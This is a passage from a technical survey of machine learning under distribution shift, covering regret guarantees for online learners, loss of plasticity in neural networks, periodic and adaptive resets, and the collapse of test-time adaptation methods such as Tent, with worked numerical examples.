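A new learner isn't slowed by old gradients, but it also hasn't learned from past data. In *Adapting to Online Distribution Shifts in Deep Learning*, Baby, Han and colleagues (2025) avoid choosing between old and new learners by running several copies of a learner, each started at a different time. After each round, they test the copies on some of the newly labelled data, which they set aside for this purpose. They then use either the most accurate copy or a weighted combination, whichever does better.

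The number of copies grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Their start times follow a pattern that ensures that, after a sudden change, at least one copy has trained on a quarter or more of the data since the change and on none from before it. If the change is the end of a fault, the bad gradients have not affected that copy's step size, and this holds even if nobody detects the fault or knows when it happened.

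When data are stable, the extra copies waste computing power, and holding out examples leaves less data for training. The method also needs the true labels after every round, so an advertising system would first have to correct for late purchases.

### What a regret guarantee promises

Many of these methods come with a mathematical guarantee about regret, which measures how much worse a learner does than some benchmark. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Regret via Discounted-to-Dynamic Reduction*, define dynamic regret over T rounds as

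Σ fₜ(xₜ) − Σ fₜ(uₜ)

where fₜ is the loss function in round t, xₜ is the learner's choice of parameters and uₜ is the benchmark's. The benchmark can change its parameters every round. If it has to keep the same ones throughout, the result is static regret, which is a poor measure in a changing world because the best fixed model may itself be bad.

The size of the guarantee depends on how much the benchmark moves. *Gradient-Variation Regret Bounds for Unconstrained Online Learning* (2026) describes the usual measure, path length, which is the total distance between the benchmark's successive parameters. Xie and colleagues use a related measure, P, based on how much those movements change the loss. For linear regression, their method's regret grows roughly as √(TP), the best possible rate. The method gradually discounts old data, as Adam does. They also cite a proof that some methods that weight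 all past data equally can have regret that grows in proportion to T, even when the world changes only mildly.

Ignoring constants, suppose P is 100 over 10,000 rounds. The bound on total regret is then 1,000, or 0.1 per round. If nothing changes for the next 990,000 rounds, the average bound falls to 0.01. If change instead continues at the same rate, P reaches 10,000 after a million rounds and the average bound is still 0.1. The average bound keeps falling only if changes become rarer or smaller. The tank's temperature never stops wandering, so a learner with the best possible step stays at its noise floor, which is consistent with every regret bound.

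Low regret doesn't mean accurate predictions either. If a sensor starts sending random numbers, the best available model will also predict badly, and a learner that predicts equally badly has no regret. The learner and the benchmark use the same labels, so missing purchase reports distort both and need not raise the regret.

Dynamic regret is a total over all rounds, so it can be low for a month even if the learner performed terribly for an hour. Baby, Han and colleagues therefore also limit the error in individual rounds, which is a stricter test. But their guarantee assumes that sudden changes are rare, and they acknowledge that some error is unavoidable for any learner when the data look very different from anything before.

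Most of these guarantees require a convex loss, where any local minimum is also a best solution overall. Neural networks generally don't have convex losses, so Fahrbach and colleagues measure their regret by the size of the gradient, which is small near any local minimum, good or bad. A network that has lost plasticity can also have small gradients, so it could score well on this measure while learning almost nothing.

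## When a neural network loses the ability to learn

An AdaGrad learner can stall because of the squared gradients it stores alongside its weights, and resetting them restores its speed. A neural network can also stall because of the weights themselves. After long training on changing data, it may learn a new task less well than a network that starts from random weights. This problem, called loss of plasticity, differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which learning new examples makes a network worse at old ones.

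### Thousands of pairs of pictures

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known demonstration in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They built a long sequence of tasks from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In each task, a network had to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. It made 250 passes through 1,200 pictures, was tested on 200 new ones, and then moved on to another pair of objects. The tasks did not get harder, so a fall in accuracy meant that the network was learning less well.

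The network classified up to 88% of the new pictures correctly in the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did only slightly better than a linear model, or worse, at every step size tested.

In a second test, the researchers trained a network on five classes of picture, then ten, and so on up to 100. At first it did better than a network retrained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it fell behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. The comparison is useful because engineers also have to choose between continuing to train a model and starting again.

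Their remedy, continual backpropagation, replaces a few of the network's units as it trains. A unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes on a simple function of the result. The method scores each unit by a running average of

size of the unit's output × total size of its outgoing weights

and occasionally replaces the unit with the lowest score. The new unit gets random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so it does not affect the predictions at first. It also gets a grace period, because its initial score of zero would otherwise make it the next to go. In one layer of 512 units, the method replaced about one unit every 200 updates. This was enough to maintain accuracy over 5,000 picture tasks and to eliminate the loss of plasticity in the second test. L2 regularisation, which pulls every weight towards zero, also worked well on the picture tasks.

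### What goes wrong inside the network

Many networks use ReLU units, which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. If a unit's sum is negative for every example, its output is always zero. Small changes to its incoming weights then don't change its output, so their gradients are zero and the unit stops learning. In another of Dohare and colleagues' tests, on handwritten digits with shuffled pixels, up to 25% of units always output zero after 800 tasks.

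A sudden change of task can kill many units at once. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained a network to memorise random labels and then reshuffled the labels. The network's confidence in its old answers first had to fall. While it fell, updates tended to push a unit's weighted sum in the same direction for every example. Some units were pushed down far enough to die. Others were pushed up until their sums were positive for every example. These units could still learn, but they behaved like linear units, which limits what the network can represent.

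Adam can make the shock worse. Suppose a weight's gradients have settled at 0.001 and jump to 1 when the task changes. Adam's average of recent gradients adjusts within a few dozen updates, but its average of their squares takes thousands. With the usual settings, the weight moves by 0.001 per update before the change and by about 0.0066 a dozen updates after it. (In the earlier example of the broken feed, the large gradients came first, so Adam's later updates were too small.) *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar experiment in which default Adam diverged and killed most of the network's units. A larger ε and a faster average of the squares prevented this.

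Weights also tend to grow during long training. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) cites a suggestion that this is a particular problem with Adam, because the step size limits each update. At 0.001 per update, a weight of 0.1 can reach zero in 100 updates, but a weight of 10 needs 10,000. Many networks have normalisation layers, which rescale signals so that multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves the output unchanged. The effect of each step then depends on its size relative to the weights, which *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025) calls the effective learning rate. If the weights grow tenfold, this rate falls to a tenth with Adam, and to a hundredth with plain gradient descent, where the gradients also shrink.

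A third change is that units come to respond alike. Dohare and colleagues measure this by breaking a layer's responses into independent patterns and finding each pattern's share pᵢ of the total strength. The effective rank is

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four equally strong patterns give an effective rank of 4. If one has 97% of the strength and the other three have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2. A network can solve its current task with a few patterns and then have few others to use when the task changes.

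The last proposed mechanism is curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. If the loss for a weight x is λx²/2, where λ is the curvature, each update with step size s multiplies x by 1 − sλ, so x diverges when s is greater than 2/λ. If the curvature is 1,000 in one direction and 1 in another, the step size must stay below 0.002, so each update covers less than 0.2% of the remaining distance to the minimum in the flatter direction.

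In 2023, Lyle and colleagues compared ordinary training with a random walk that took steps of the same length. The sharpest curvature of the loss grew much faster under training, and updates that improved performance on some examples began to worsen it on others. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) proposes a different cause, in which the loss becomes flat in more and more directions.

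### Which of these are causes?

All four changes can accompany loss of plasticity, but they may not all cause it. In 2023, Lyle and colleagues trained 128 agents and measured the size and rank of their weights, the rank of their representations and the number of inactive units. Each quantity was associated with better plasticity in one task and worse plasticity in another. They argued that a quantity cannot be a cause if its correlation with plasticity reverses between tasks.

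That rule is too strict, as Lyle and colleagues' own later paper, from 2024, shows. A network whose units have all died has no gradients, so its weights stop growing. The most damaged networks can therefore have smaller weights than mildly damaged ones, even if weight growth did some of the damage. The 2024 paper treats weight growth as one of several independent causes.

Experiments that change one mechanism at a time are better evidence. The 2024 study combined L2 regularisation, which limits weight growth, with layer normalisation, which keeps each layer's weighted sums in a normal range. The combination prevented the loss of plasticity in all the classification problems tested, while no fix for a single mechanism worked in every case. Inactive units are one cause, because they cannot learn. But networks with "leaky" units, which still pass on a small signal when their weighted sum is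 negative, can also lose plasticity.

The evidence that low rank causes the problem is weaker. On the shuffled digits, Dohare and colleagues almost eliminated the loss of learning ability by shrinking all the weights and adding random noise to them, even though the effective rank was lower than under ordinary training.

High rank doesn't guarantee that a network can learn, either. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* by constructing a network that can't. It has 100 possible inputs, and its representation has an effective rank of 98. But its units are inactive for two of the inputs, the only ones it predicts wrongly, so every gradient is zero. The example is artificial, but it shows that a measure that ignores the labels can miss a complete failure to learn.

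They also tested how well several measures could rank saved networks by how much each would improve on a new task. The table gives the share of pairs ranked correctly for improvement over 100 further updates. Guessing would get about 50% right.

| Measure | Slowly changing inputs | Shuffled digits |
|---|---|---|
| Optimization readiness | 97.7% | 89.9% |
| Effective rank of the representation | 70.4% | 87.3% |
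| Rank of the curvature matrix | 74.6% | 71.7% |
| Share of active units | 67.9% | 39.1% |

Optimization readiness is the researchers' own measure. If g is the average gradient on the new task, L the loss and V the variance of the gradient between batches, it is

(|g|² / L) × |g|² / (|g|² + V)

The first factor is large when the gradient is strong compared with the remaining loss, and the second is close to 1 when noise is low. This measure has the advantage of using the new task's labels and gradients. An engineer can use it to judge whether a network is likely to learn a task, but not to find out why it can't.

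Several mechanisms may act through curvature, since larger weights often make the loss sharper. But curvature alone is not a reliable sign that a network is losing the ability to learn. In *A Unified Noise-Curvature View of Loss of Trainability*, Baveja, Lewandowski and Schmidt (2025) found two networks whose sharpness rose in much the same way, but only one stopped learning.

### Noisy sensors and noisy actions

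Bordne and Biedenkapp tested whether noise makes the problem worse in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Environments* (October 2026). They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from the rewards its actions bring. Their agents controlled simulated bodies in walker-run and two harder tasks, humanoid-walk and quadruped-run. Each agent trained for a million steps, with five runs per setup. The researchers added random noise either to the agent's observations, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in the hardest tests, or to its actions, with a standard deviation of up to 0.3.

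The experiment compared the standard learner with versions that used layer normalisation, periodic resets or both. A reset replaced all the weights and Adam's running averages every 200,000 steps.

To measure plasticity, they gave a network new targets, each equal to its current prediction plus sin ε, where ε was a random number between 0 and 2π. They then trained it for a fixed number of steps and calculated

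plasticity = (loss before − loss after) / loss before

The average of sin² ε is ½, so the loss starts at about 0.5 for any network. If training reduces it to 0.1, plasticity is 0.8. In 2023, Lyle and colleagues used a measure that shifted all targets by the same amount, so the starting loss depended more on the network.

Resets improved the final scores on the two harder tasks but not on walker-run. Averaged over the three tasks, resets helped more as observation noise increased. They also helped under action noise, but their advantage did not grow as that noise increased. Resets alone did better than resets with layer normalisation at every level of observation noise.

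The growing advantage is partly due to how the scores were scaled. The researchers scored each agent relative to the best setup at the same noise level, because noise lowers the highest score any agent can reach. Suppose a random agent scores 0, and noise cuts the best agent's score from 800 to 200 and the standard learner's from 600 to 100. The gap halves from 200 points to 100, but doubles from 25% to 50% of the best score. The relative comparison is reasonable, but it doesn't mean that resets recover more points as noise increases. On humanoid-walk, all four versions ended up with similar scores at the highest observation noise.

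Noise had opposite effects on plasticity in different tasks. On quadruped-run, more noise produced more networks with low plasticity, and most runs that failed to beat random behaviour had lost nearly all their plasticity. On humanoid-walk, the effect was similar but weaker. On walker-run, noise left the networks more plastic, perhaps because it stopped them from settling too early on a simple way of moving.

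Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that noise and plasticity loss reinforce each other on hard tasks. They controlled the noise, so their evidence that it reduces plasticity is fairly good. Their evidence that lower plasticity then causes failure is weaker, because they compared average plasticity with final scores, and failure may itself reduce plasticity.

In the worst case, the main problem was unstable value estimates. These agents predict the total future reward of an action and train on targets of the form

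reward + 0.99 × predicted value of the next step

An overestimate at the next step therefore raises the current target, and the errors can compound. If rewards never exceed 1, no true value can exceed 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, but the formula does not cap the predictions. With high observation noise on quadruped-run, the standard learner's estimates grew dramatically and training never recovered. This did not happen on humanoid-walk, so the result depends heavily on one task.

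Runaway estimates can also damage plasticity. In 2024, Lyle and colleagues trained networks on fixed random targets, adding the same constant to every target. The larger the constant, the worse the networks later learned new targets, even though the data had not changed during the first stage. Resets may therefore help noisy agents mainly by interrupting the growth of their value estimates. A click-prediction model would benefit less from this effect, because its labels come from people's clicks, not its own predictions.

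### Sudden and gradual change

Most plasticity experiments switch abruptly between unrelated tasks. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (Liu and Mou, February 2026) argues that this abruptness exaggerates the loss of plasticity. In one test, a network had to memorise random labels for handwritten digits, with new labels for each task. When the labels changed all at once, training accuracy fell from 100% to the level of guessing after 50 tasks. When they changed in 50 small stages, accuracy stayed nearly perfect. Changing them in two large stages helped somewhat, and finer changes helped more.

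The digit experiment does not closely resemble gradual change in the world. Its intermediate labels first faded to "all ten digits are equally likely" and then sharpened into the new labels. The network's predictions could therefore become less confident before it learned anything new, which is more like a gentle reset. But the researchers also mixed old and new examples in changing proportions, which is more realistic, and this worked well on two text tasks.

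Liu and Mou also prove that gradient descent can follow a moving minimum of the loss if each move is small enough. The proof assumes that every change only shifts or stretches the loss around the old solution, so it does not cover changes that make the old solution a bad one.

The 2024 experiments by Lyle and colleagues support the main finding. They randomised between 1% and 100% of a dataset's labels at a time, and did so more often when the share was smaller, so that the total change was the same for every network. Changing 1% at a time did little harm, but performance fell much faster at 10%.

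Gradual change is not always safe, however. Dohare and colleagues tested small networks on a stream in which one input bit flipped at regular intervals while the rule linking inputs to targets stayed fixed. Error still rose over time with all six kinds of unit they tried. These networks had only five hidden units and were too simple to represent the rule, so they had to keep adjusting. In another of their tests, a simulated ant walked on a floor with constant friction. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, although its surroundings never changed. (Its data did change, because the way it walked affected what it observed.)

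Shopping habits usually drift, while a broken feed changes a deployed model's data suddenly, once when it fails and again when engineers repair it. In the benchmarks, it typically takes dozens or thousands of sudden changes to seriously damage a network's plasticity. A single fault causes only two, so it probably threatens an AdaGrad learner's step size more than a network's plasticity.

### Should the step size go up or down?

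If weight growth has made a network's steps too small relative to its weights, raising the step size might restore learning without a reset. In 2025, Lyle and colleagues did this while rescaling the weights to their original size. They trained an image classifier on 10%, 50% or all of a dataset for 70 passes, then on the whole dataset for another 70. They raised the step size at the start of the second stage and then gradually lowered it. The final accuracy was the same whichever share of the data came first. Raising the step size without controlling the weights worked less well. A version of the method for data that change at unknown times raises the step size when the loss shifts suddenly.

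Baveja and colleagues mostly recommend the opposite. Their starting point is that an update reduces the loss on average if

step size < (2 / C) × |g|² / (|g|² + σ²/B)

where C is the greatest curvature along the update, g the true gradient, σ² the variance of the gradient from one example and B the number of examples in a batch. Suppose |g|² is 1 and σ²/B is also 1. The limit is then 1/C. If |g|² falls to 0.01 while the noise stays the same, the limit falls to about 0.02/C, and a step that used to help now mostly follows noise. They add a second limit that tightens when curvature fluctuates, and their scheduler adjusts each layer's step to satisfy both.

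On 40 random-label tasks, a network with L2 regularisation fell to chance performance at its normal step size. It kept improving with the scheduler, which cut the step size far below its starting value of 0.001. Another network performed near chance from the start under ordinary training, even with a reset at each task. The step size was probably too large for that network, so the scheduler's success there is not evidence that it restores lost plasticity.

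The two approaches conflict less than they appear to. Lyle and colleagues increase the step size only briefly, and Baveja and colleagues' scheduler sometimes increases it before lowering it. Both are broadly consistent with the schedule that Fahrbach and colleagues derived for simpler models, which uses large steps after a change and smaller ones as the learner catches up.

### What a reset costs

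A full reset discards everything in the weights, so performance drops until the new network has relearned it. *AltNet* (Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva, 2026) measured the effect of resets on four simulated control tasks, averaging scores over the whole of training to count both the drops and the later gains. With one update per agent step, the average score was 430 without resets and 467 with them, but resets lowered the score on two of the four tasks. With four updates per step, resets helped on all four tasks and raised the average from 409 to 565. More training on stored experience evidently helps a new network catch up.

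Their own method keeps two networks. One acts while the other learns in the background from the same stored experience. At regular intervals they swap roles, and the method resets the network that has just stopped acting. Its average score was 543 with one update per step and 617 with four, and performance did not drop suddenly after resets. Two smaller networks with the same total size as one standard network did almost as well, so the advantage did not come from having more parameters.

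Without a second network, a reset is worthwhile only if the learner runs for long enough afterwards. Suppose the new network's error rate is 10 percentage points higher than the old one's on the first day and 1 point lower from then on. The new network needs ten more days to make up for the first, so if the data change completely every week, it never catches up.

A company that regularly retrains its model from scratch already gets much the same benefit, because the old model can stay in service until the new one is ready. Dohare and colleagues describe retraining from scratch as the most common way to add substantial new data. Each retrained model starts with fresh weights, so loss of plasticity is mainly a danger for learners that keep their weights for months. For those learners, replacing a few little-used units at a time takes less computation than retraining and causes much less disruption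 than a full reset.

### Evidence from real data

These studies used benchmarks and simulations, so they do not establish how often deployed models lose plasticity. In the test closest to field conditions, Lyle and colleagues trained networks on wildlife-camera photographs from one location for 2,000 updates, switched to another location, and repeated this 20 times. Networks with layer normalisation and L2 regularisation reached a lower loss than those without, and the gap widened over time. The photographs and the differences between locations were real, but the researchers chose when to switch. Some locations were also harder than others, so the loss did not rise steadily from one to the next.

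Engineers could check for this problem in a live system by taking a snapshot of a stalled learner and training three versions on the same recent data. The first continues unchanged, the second keeps its weights but resets the optimiser's record, and the third is a new network that has already trained on enough stored data to make the comparison fair. If the new network does no better than the unchanged one, the learner has probably reached its noise floor. If resetting the optimiser's record restores learning, the steps had become too small. If only the new network improves, the likely cause is loss of plasticity.

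## Models that adapt without labels, and how they collapse

The online learners described so far all receive labels or rewards. When a car's camera first records fog, the classifier that processes its images receives neither, because nobody is there to label them. In test-time adaptation, a deployed classifier adjusts to such inputs by training on its own predictions.

### How Tent adjusts a classifier

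Much of the later work builds on *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020), which changes only the network's normalisation layers. Each of these layers subtracts a signal's mean, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. Tent recomputes the means and standard deviations from each batch of live images, and adjusts the scales and shifts by gradient descent. The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the model's parameters.

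Without labels, Tent can't minimise the prediction error, so it minimises the entropy of the predictions instead. If the model gives class k a probability of pₖ, then

entropy = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

With two classes, a 50–50 prediction has an entropy of 0.69 and a fully confident one has an entropy of 0. Wang and colleagues found that more confident predictions were more often correct, and that entropy rose as images became more corrupted. Making the predictions more confident might therefore recover some of the accuracy lost to corruption.

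Tent often helped. On ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption such as blur, snow and fog to ImageNet photographs, Tent had an error of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for recomputing only the means and standard deviations. But it failed on a harder shift, raising error from 71.3% to 79.8% when a model trained on handwritten digits was tested on photographed house numbers.

### How confidence turns into collapse

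Suppose a classifier sees one picture of a cat and one of a dog, and fog has made both look slightly more like cats. It gives the cat picture an 80% probability of being a cat and the dog picture 40%, so both predictions are still correct. It then adds the same number to both log-odds, chosen to lower the average entropy of its predictions.

| Number added | Probability of "cat" for the cat picture | Probability of "cat" for the dog picture | Average entropy |
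|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| Very large | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Entropy falls at every step, although the dog prediction becomes wrong. The cat prediction starts out more confident, so it dominates the update. Multiplying both log-odds by a large number would also bring the entropy to zero, while keeping both predictions correct. The objective doesn't distinguish between the two outcomes. If the model reaches the wrong one, more unlabelled pictures will not correct it. This differs from loss of plasticity, because labels could probably still correct the model.

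Wang and colleagues knew that a model could trivially bring a single prediction's entropy to zero by assigning all probability to one class, and they relied on training with batches to prevent this. Batches help only while the predictions in them differ. Kang and Guo (2026) prove in *CAMA* that if every image in a batch has the same top class, that class's average probability is at least e^(−average entropy). For example, if the average entropy is 0.1, the average probability is at least 90%.

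One remedy is to reward variety across the batch by maximising

entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

This reward is 0.69 if the model confidently gets both pictures right and 0 if it calls both cats. But Kang and Guo show that the reward nearly vanishes when corruption leaves the model unable to tell images apart, which is when collapse is most likely. They therefore also pull the average prediction towards class proportions estimated at the start of the stream. This prevented every collapse they observed, but their main tests restarted the model for each corruption. If the true proportions changed later in a long stream, the fixed estimate could make the model's predictions worse.

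### What longer tests revealed

Early tests of Tent and similar methods also reset the model for each corruption. Researchers then joined the corruptions into a single stream of 750,000 images, which was long enough to show Tent collapsing but too short to show some of its successors doing the same. The corruptions also varied in difficulty, so a fall in accuracy could just mean the images had become harder.

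*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduces a benchmark called Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), with 7.5 million images in each run. One corruption gradually fades as another grows, and the mixture is chosen so that a model that never adapts keeps roughly the same accuracy throughout. The benchmark has three levels of difficulty, with nine runs at each. The table gives average accuracy for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier.

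| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New means and standard deviations only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Press and colleagues say that a model has collapsed if its accuracy falls below that of a model that never adapts. By this standard, six of the seven earlier methods that trained on their own predictions collapsed on at least two levels. One of the six was ETA, which skips uncertain and repetitive predictions and had looked stable on the shorter stream, with an accuracy of 43.8%. The exception was EATA, which also penalises large changes to the weights, but it collapsed with another type of network, a vision transformer.

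RDumb is ETA with the original weights restored every 1,000 updates, or 64,000 images. On the Medium level, this raised accuracy from 1.1% to 38.9%. The resets lost little accuracy here because ETA reached its best accuracy on a new corruption after about 200 updates and then declined more slowly than it had risen. In preliminary tests, the exact interval made little difference, with accuracy between 46.0% and 46.7% for every interval from 500 to 2,000 updates.

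Resets did not always improve performance. On the Hard level, one of the nine networks tested reached 8.0% with RDumb and 9.3% without adaptation.

### Filtering out unreliable predictions

If wrong predictions cause collapse, one solution is to train only on predictions that are probably right. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) describes discarding unreliable images as the standard approach. Most filters keep images whose predictions have low entropy, meaning the model is confident, but confident predictions can be wrong. *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports a method that trained on 28% of the images in a dataset, although the model predicted only 15% of the dataset correctly. Even if the method kept every correctly predicted image, nearly half of the images it trained on had wrong predictions.

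An entropy filter also fails to screen out images that belong to none of the classes. *Reliable Neural Collapse Approximation for Open-World Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) found that images of pure random noise overlapped in entropy with valid images. A broken camera could therefore keep supplying training examples that pass the filter.

A stricter threshold discards more useful images, and a looser one lets in more errors. When Press and colleagues loosened EATA's threshold from 40% to 70% of the maximum entropy, its accuracy fell almost to chance. RDumb did not collapse with the same threshold.

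It is also unclear which model should do the filtering. The original model wasn't trained on the new conditions, so it rejects many images it should keep. The adapting model fits the new conditions better, but its errors accumulate. In *Stabilizing Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation via Primary-Auxiliary Filtering and Knowledge-Integrated Prediction* (2025), a filter based on the adapting model was accurate for about 300 batches and then got much worse.

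Several methods use a second copy of the network, called the teacher, to try to make training targets steadier. After each update, the teacher typically keeps 99.9% of its own weights and takes 0.1% from the adapting model. The original weights make up 37% of the teacher after 1,000 updates, but 0.005% after 10,000. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* that such a teacher usually delays collapse without preventing it. With one simple training objective, accuracy was 27.3% on a single pass through ImageNet-C but averaged 7.9% over 20 passes. With a teacher that never changed, accuracy averaged 31.3% over the 20 passes.

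A frozen teacher can also prevent useful learning. Over 20 passes, CoTTA reached 52.8% with its usual moving teacher and 35.4% with a frozen one. On CCC, the frozen teacher did better, reaching 26.3% compared with 8.3% for the moving one. An engineer who doesn't know how long the stream will last or how much it will change would have trouble choosing between them.

### Small batches and changing classes

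Tent needs batches that represent the whole stream. Suppose a signal inside the network is 2 for dogs and 0 for cats. In an evenly mixed batch, the mean is 1, so subtracting it leaves +1 for dogs and −1 for cats. In a batch of only dogs, the mean is 2, so every dog gets 0 and the signal no longer identifies them.

Images that arrive close together are often similar, which makes a batch less informative than its size suggests. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, derive an effective batch size of

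B / [1 + 4√r / (1 − √r)]

where B is the actual size and r, between 0 and 1, measures how slowly the dependence between batches of data fades. If r is 0.25, a batch of 64 is worth about 13 independent images.

The extreme case is adapting to one image at a time. Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Batch Size Can Be One* by running three recent methods on foggy images 100 times, with the images in different orders. Accuracy fell below 5% in 66% of runs for DeYO, 33% for ReCAP and 62% for SaTeen. The network's normalisation didn't depend on the other images in a batch, so poor batch statistics did not cause these failures. Hwang and colleagues instead blame entropy minimisation for reinforcing confident mistakes. Because results varied between runs, a single successful trial is weak evidence that a method is safe.

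Changing class proportions make collapse harder to detect. If a model suddenly labels nearly every image a dog, it may have collapsed, or most of the images may really show dogs. Hwang and colleagues distinguish the two cases by storing one image for each predicted class and regularly reclassifying the whole set. If more than a quarter of the stored images get the same label, the system restores the original weights. A long run of dogs doesn't trigger a reset by itself, because the stored set still contains images of the other classes.

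Their method also replaces entropy with fixed targets for each class, calculated before deployment. On a continuous stream of all 15 corruptions in random class order, it averaged 40.8%, compared with 27.3% for the best of six other methods. With a vision transformer, it led by only about one point. The comparison did not include RDumb, so it doesn't show whether the method beats periodic resets.

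### Do newer methods beat periodic resets?

A fixed schedule often resets a model that is working well. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) measured this for RDumb on difficult CCC streams. About 40% of resets lowered accuracy, by an average of 11.55 points, and the model then took an average of 214 batches to recover. The other resets raised accuracy by an average of 4.32 points. On average, resets therefore lowered accuracy slightly at first, even though they were essential over the whole stream.

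Their alternative resets the model when its predictions become more concentrated on a few classes than they have been on average recently. It mainly resets the layers nearest the output, where errors tend to start, and resets more layers when the predictions are more concentrated. Because the threshold follows the recent average, a stream that always contains mostly dogs need not cause constant resets.

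They added each kind of reset to ROID, a method that continually mixes some of the original weights back into the model. With ResNet-50 on the Hard level of CCC, accuracy was 12.5% without resets, 15.4% with periodic resets and 22.2% with adaptive ones. The next table gives their results for a vision transformer, including results for ranked entropy minimisation, which hides increasing amounts of each image and keeps the predictions less confident when more is hidden (Han, Na and Hwang, 2025, *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*).

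| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 54.9% | 41.7% | 14.8% |
| Ranked entropy minimisation | 66.2% | 58.0% | 11.0% |
| ROID | 60.9% | 52.2% | 14.3% |
| ROID with periodic resets | 60.6% | 51.7% | 25.7% |
| ROID with adaptive resets | 61.5% | 53.6% | 28.1% |

Newer methods can clearly beat periodic resets, but not at every difficulty level. Ranked entropy minimisation was the most accurate method on the Easy and Medium levels but did worse than no adaptation on Hard. Adaptive resets beat periodic ones at every level, though by only one or two points on the easier streams. Lim and colleagues chose the settings for adaptive resets using a small part of the Hard data, which may have improved their results on that level. Adaptive resets also take about 60% longer per batch than ROID with periodic resets.

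The advantage of adaptive resets seems to depend on how fast conditions change. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) reset the model whenever the entropy of its predictions moved unusually far from its recent average. On one-million-image streams from the Medium level, this beat RDumb by 5.7 points when the corruptions changed fastest but by only 0.5 points when they changed slowest. The study is small, and its figures for partial resets are inconsistent, so the comparison with full resets is more trustworthy.

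The ranking of methods also depends on batch size. Across five long benchmarks, Sójka and colleagues found that RDumb, a simple three-year-old baseline, had the best average accuracy (53.3%) with batches of 64, the setting for which its developers tuned it. With batches of 10, its accuracy fell to 46.2%, below the 48.8% of the best method with a frozen teacher.

### When the shift is permanent

Resetting to the original weights makes most sense if conditions may return to normal. If a camera's lens is permanently scratched, each reset discards what the model has learned about the scratch. Suppose the original model classifies 20% of pictures taken through the scratched lens correctly and the adapted one 50%, and that accuracy climbs steadily over 200 updates after each reset. With a reset every 1,000 updates, average accuracy is 47% instead of 50%. Losing three percentage points may be reasonable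 if it avoids collapse, but the loss continues for as long as the model is in use.

A reset loses more if the model could have kept improving. Lim and colleagues repeated a sequence of four difficult corruptions 20 times. Between the first and last passes, ROID's accuracy went from 35.6% to 35.8% with periodic resets, and from 35.7% to 43.0% with adaptive resets. Their adaptive method resets only some layers, and pulls important parameters back towards averages from before earlier resets.

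For a permanent change, engineers can do better by collecting some labelled pictures, retraining the model and using the new weights as the reset point. Later resets would return the model to weights that suit the scratched lens. If labels are expensive, the model can request a limited number while it adapts. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) develops this approach.

Labels are essential under concept drift. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a road surface whose appearance meant "safe" when dry but means "unsafe" when wet. If a model confidently calls the wet road safe, its prediction already has low entropy, so Tent would leave the mistake in place or make the model more confident in it. Resetting would not help either, because the original model makes the same mistake.

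## Choosing a less accurate system that fails less badly

When a model's camera has a scratched lens, resetting the model regularly lowers accuracy by a few points but avoids a collapse. Engineers face a similar choice with any feature that is sometimes missing. They can build a model that relies on it heavily, relies on it less, or never uses it.

Take the model that never uses the feature as the baseline. Suppose a normal model is 2 percentage points more accurate than the baseline when the feature is present, but 15 points less accurate when it is missing. A robust model, trained with the feature sometimes hidden, gains 1.5 points and loses only 1. If the feature is missing for a share *p* of predictions, the average gains over the baseline are

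normal model: 2(1 − p) − 15p = 2 − 17p

robust model: 1.5(1 − p) − p = 1.5 − 2.5p

The robust model is better on average once *p* exceeds 0.5/14.5, or about 3.4%. It beats the baseline until *p* reaches 60%, while the normal model falls below it at about 12%.

A feature that is missing 3.4% of the time is down for about 25 hours a month, which is a lot for a well-run feed. At 1%, the normal model is still ahead, 1.83 points to 1.48. But *p* is easy to underestimate. A single two-week outage takes up 3.8% of a year, and an engineer who looked only at data from a year without one might estimate *p* to be near zero. *p* is also the share of predictions made without the feature, which can be higher than the share of hours the feature is down. If the bank's payment counter is down 2% of the time, but mostly when shops are busiest, the count might be missing for 5% of payments.

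### When the worst day matters more

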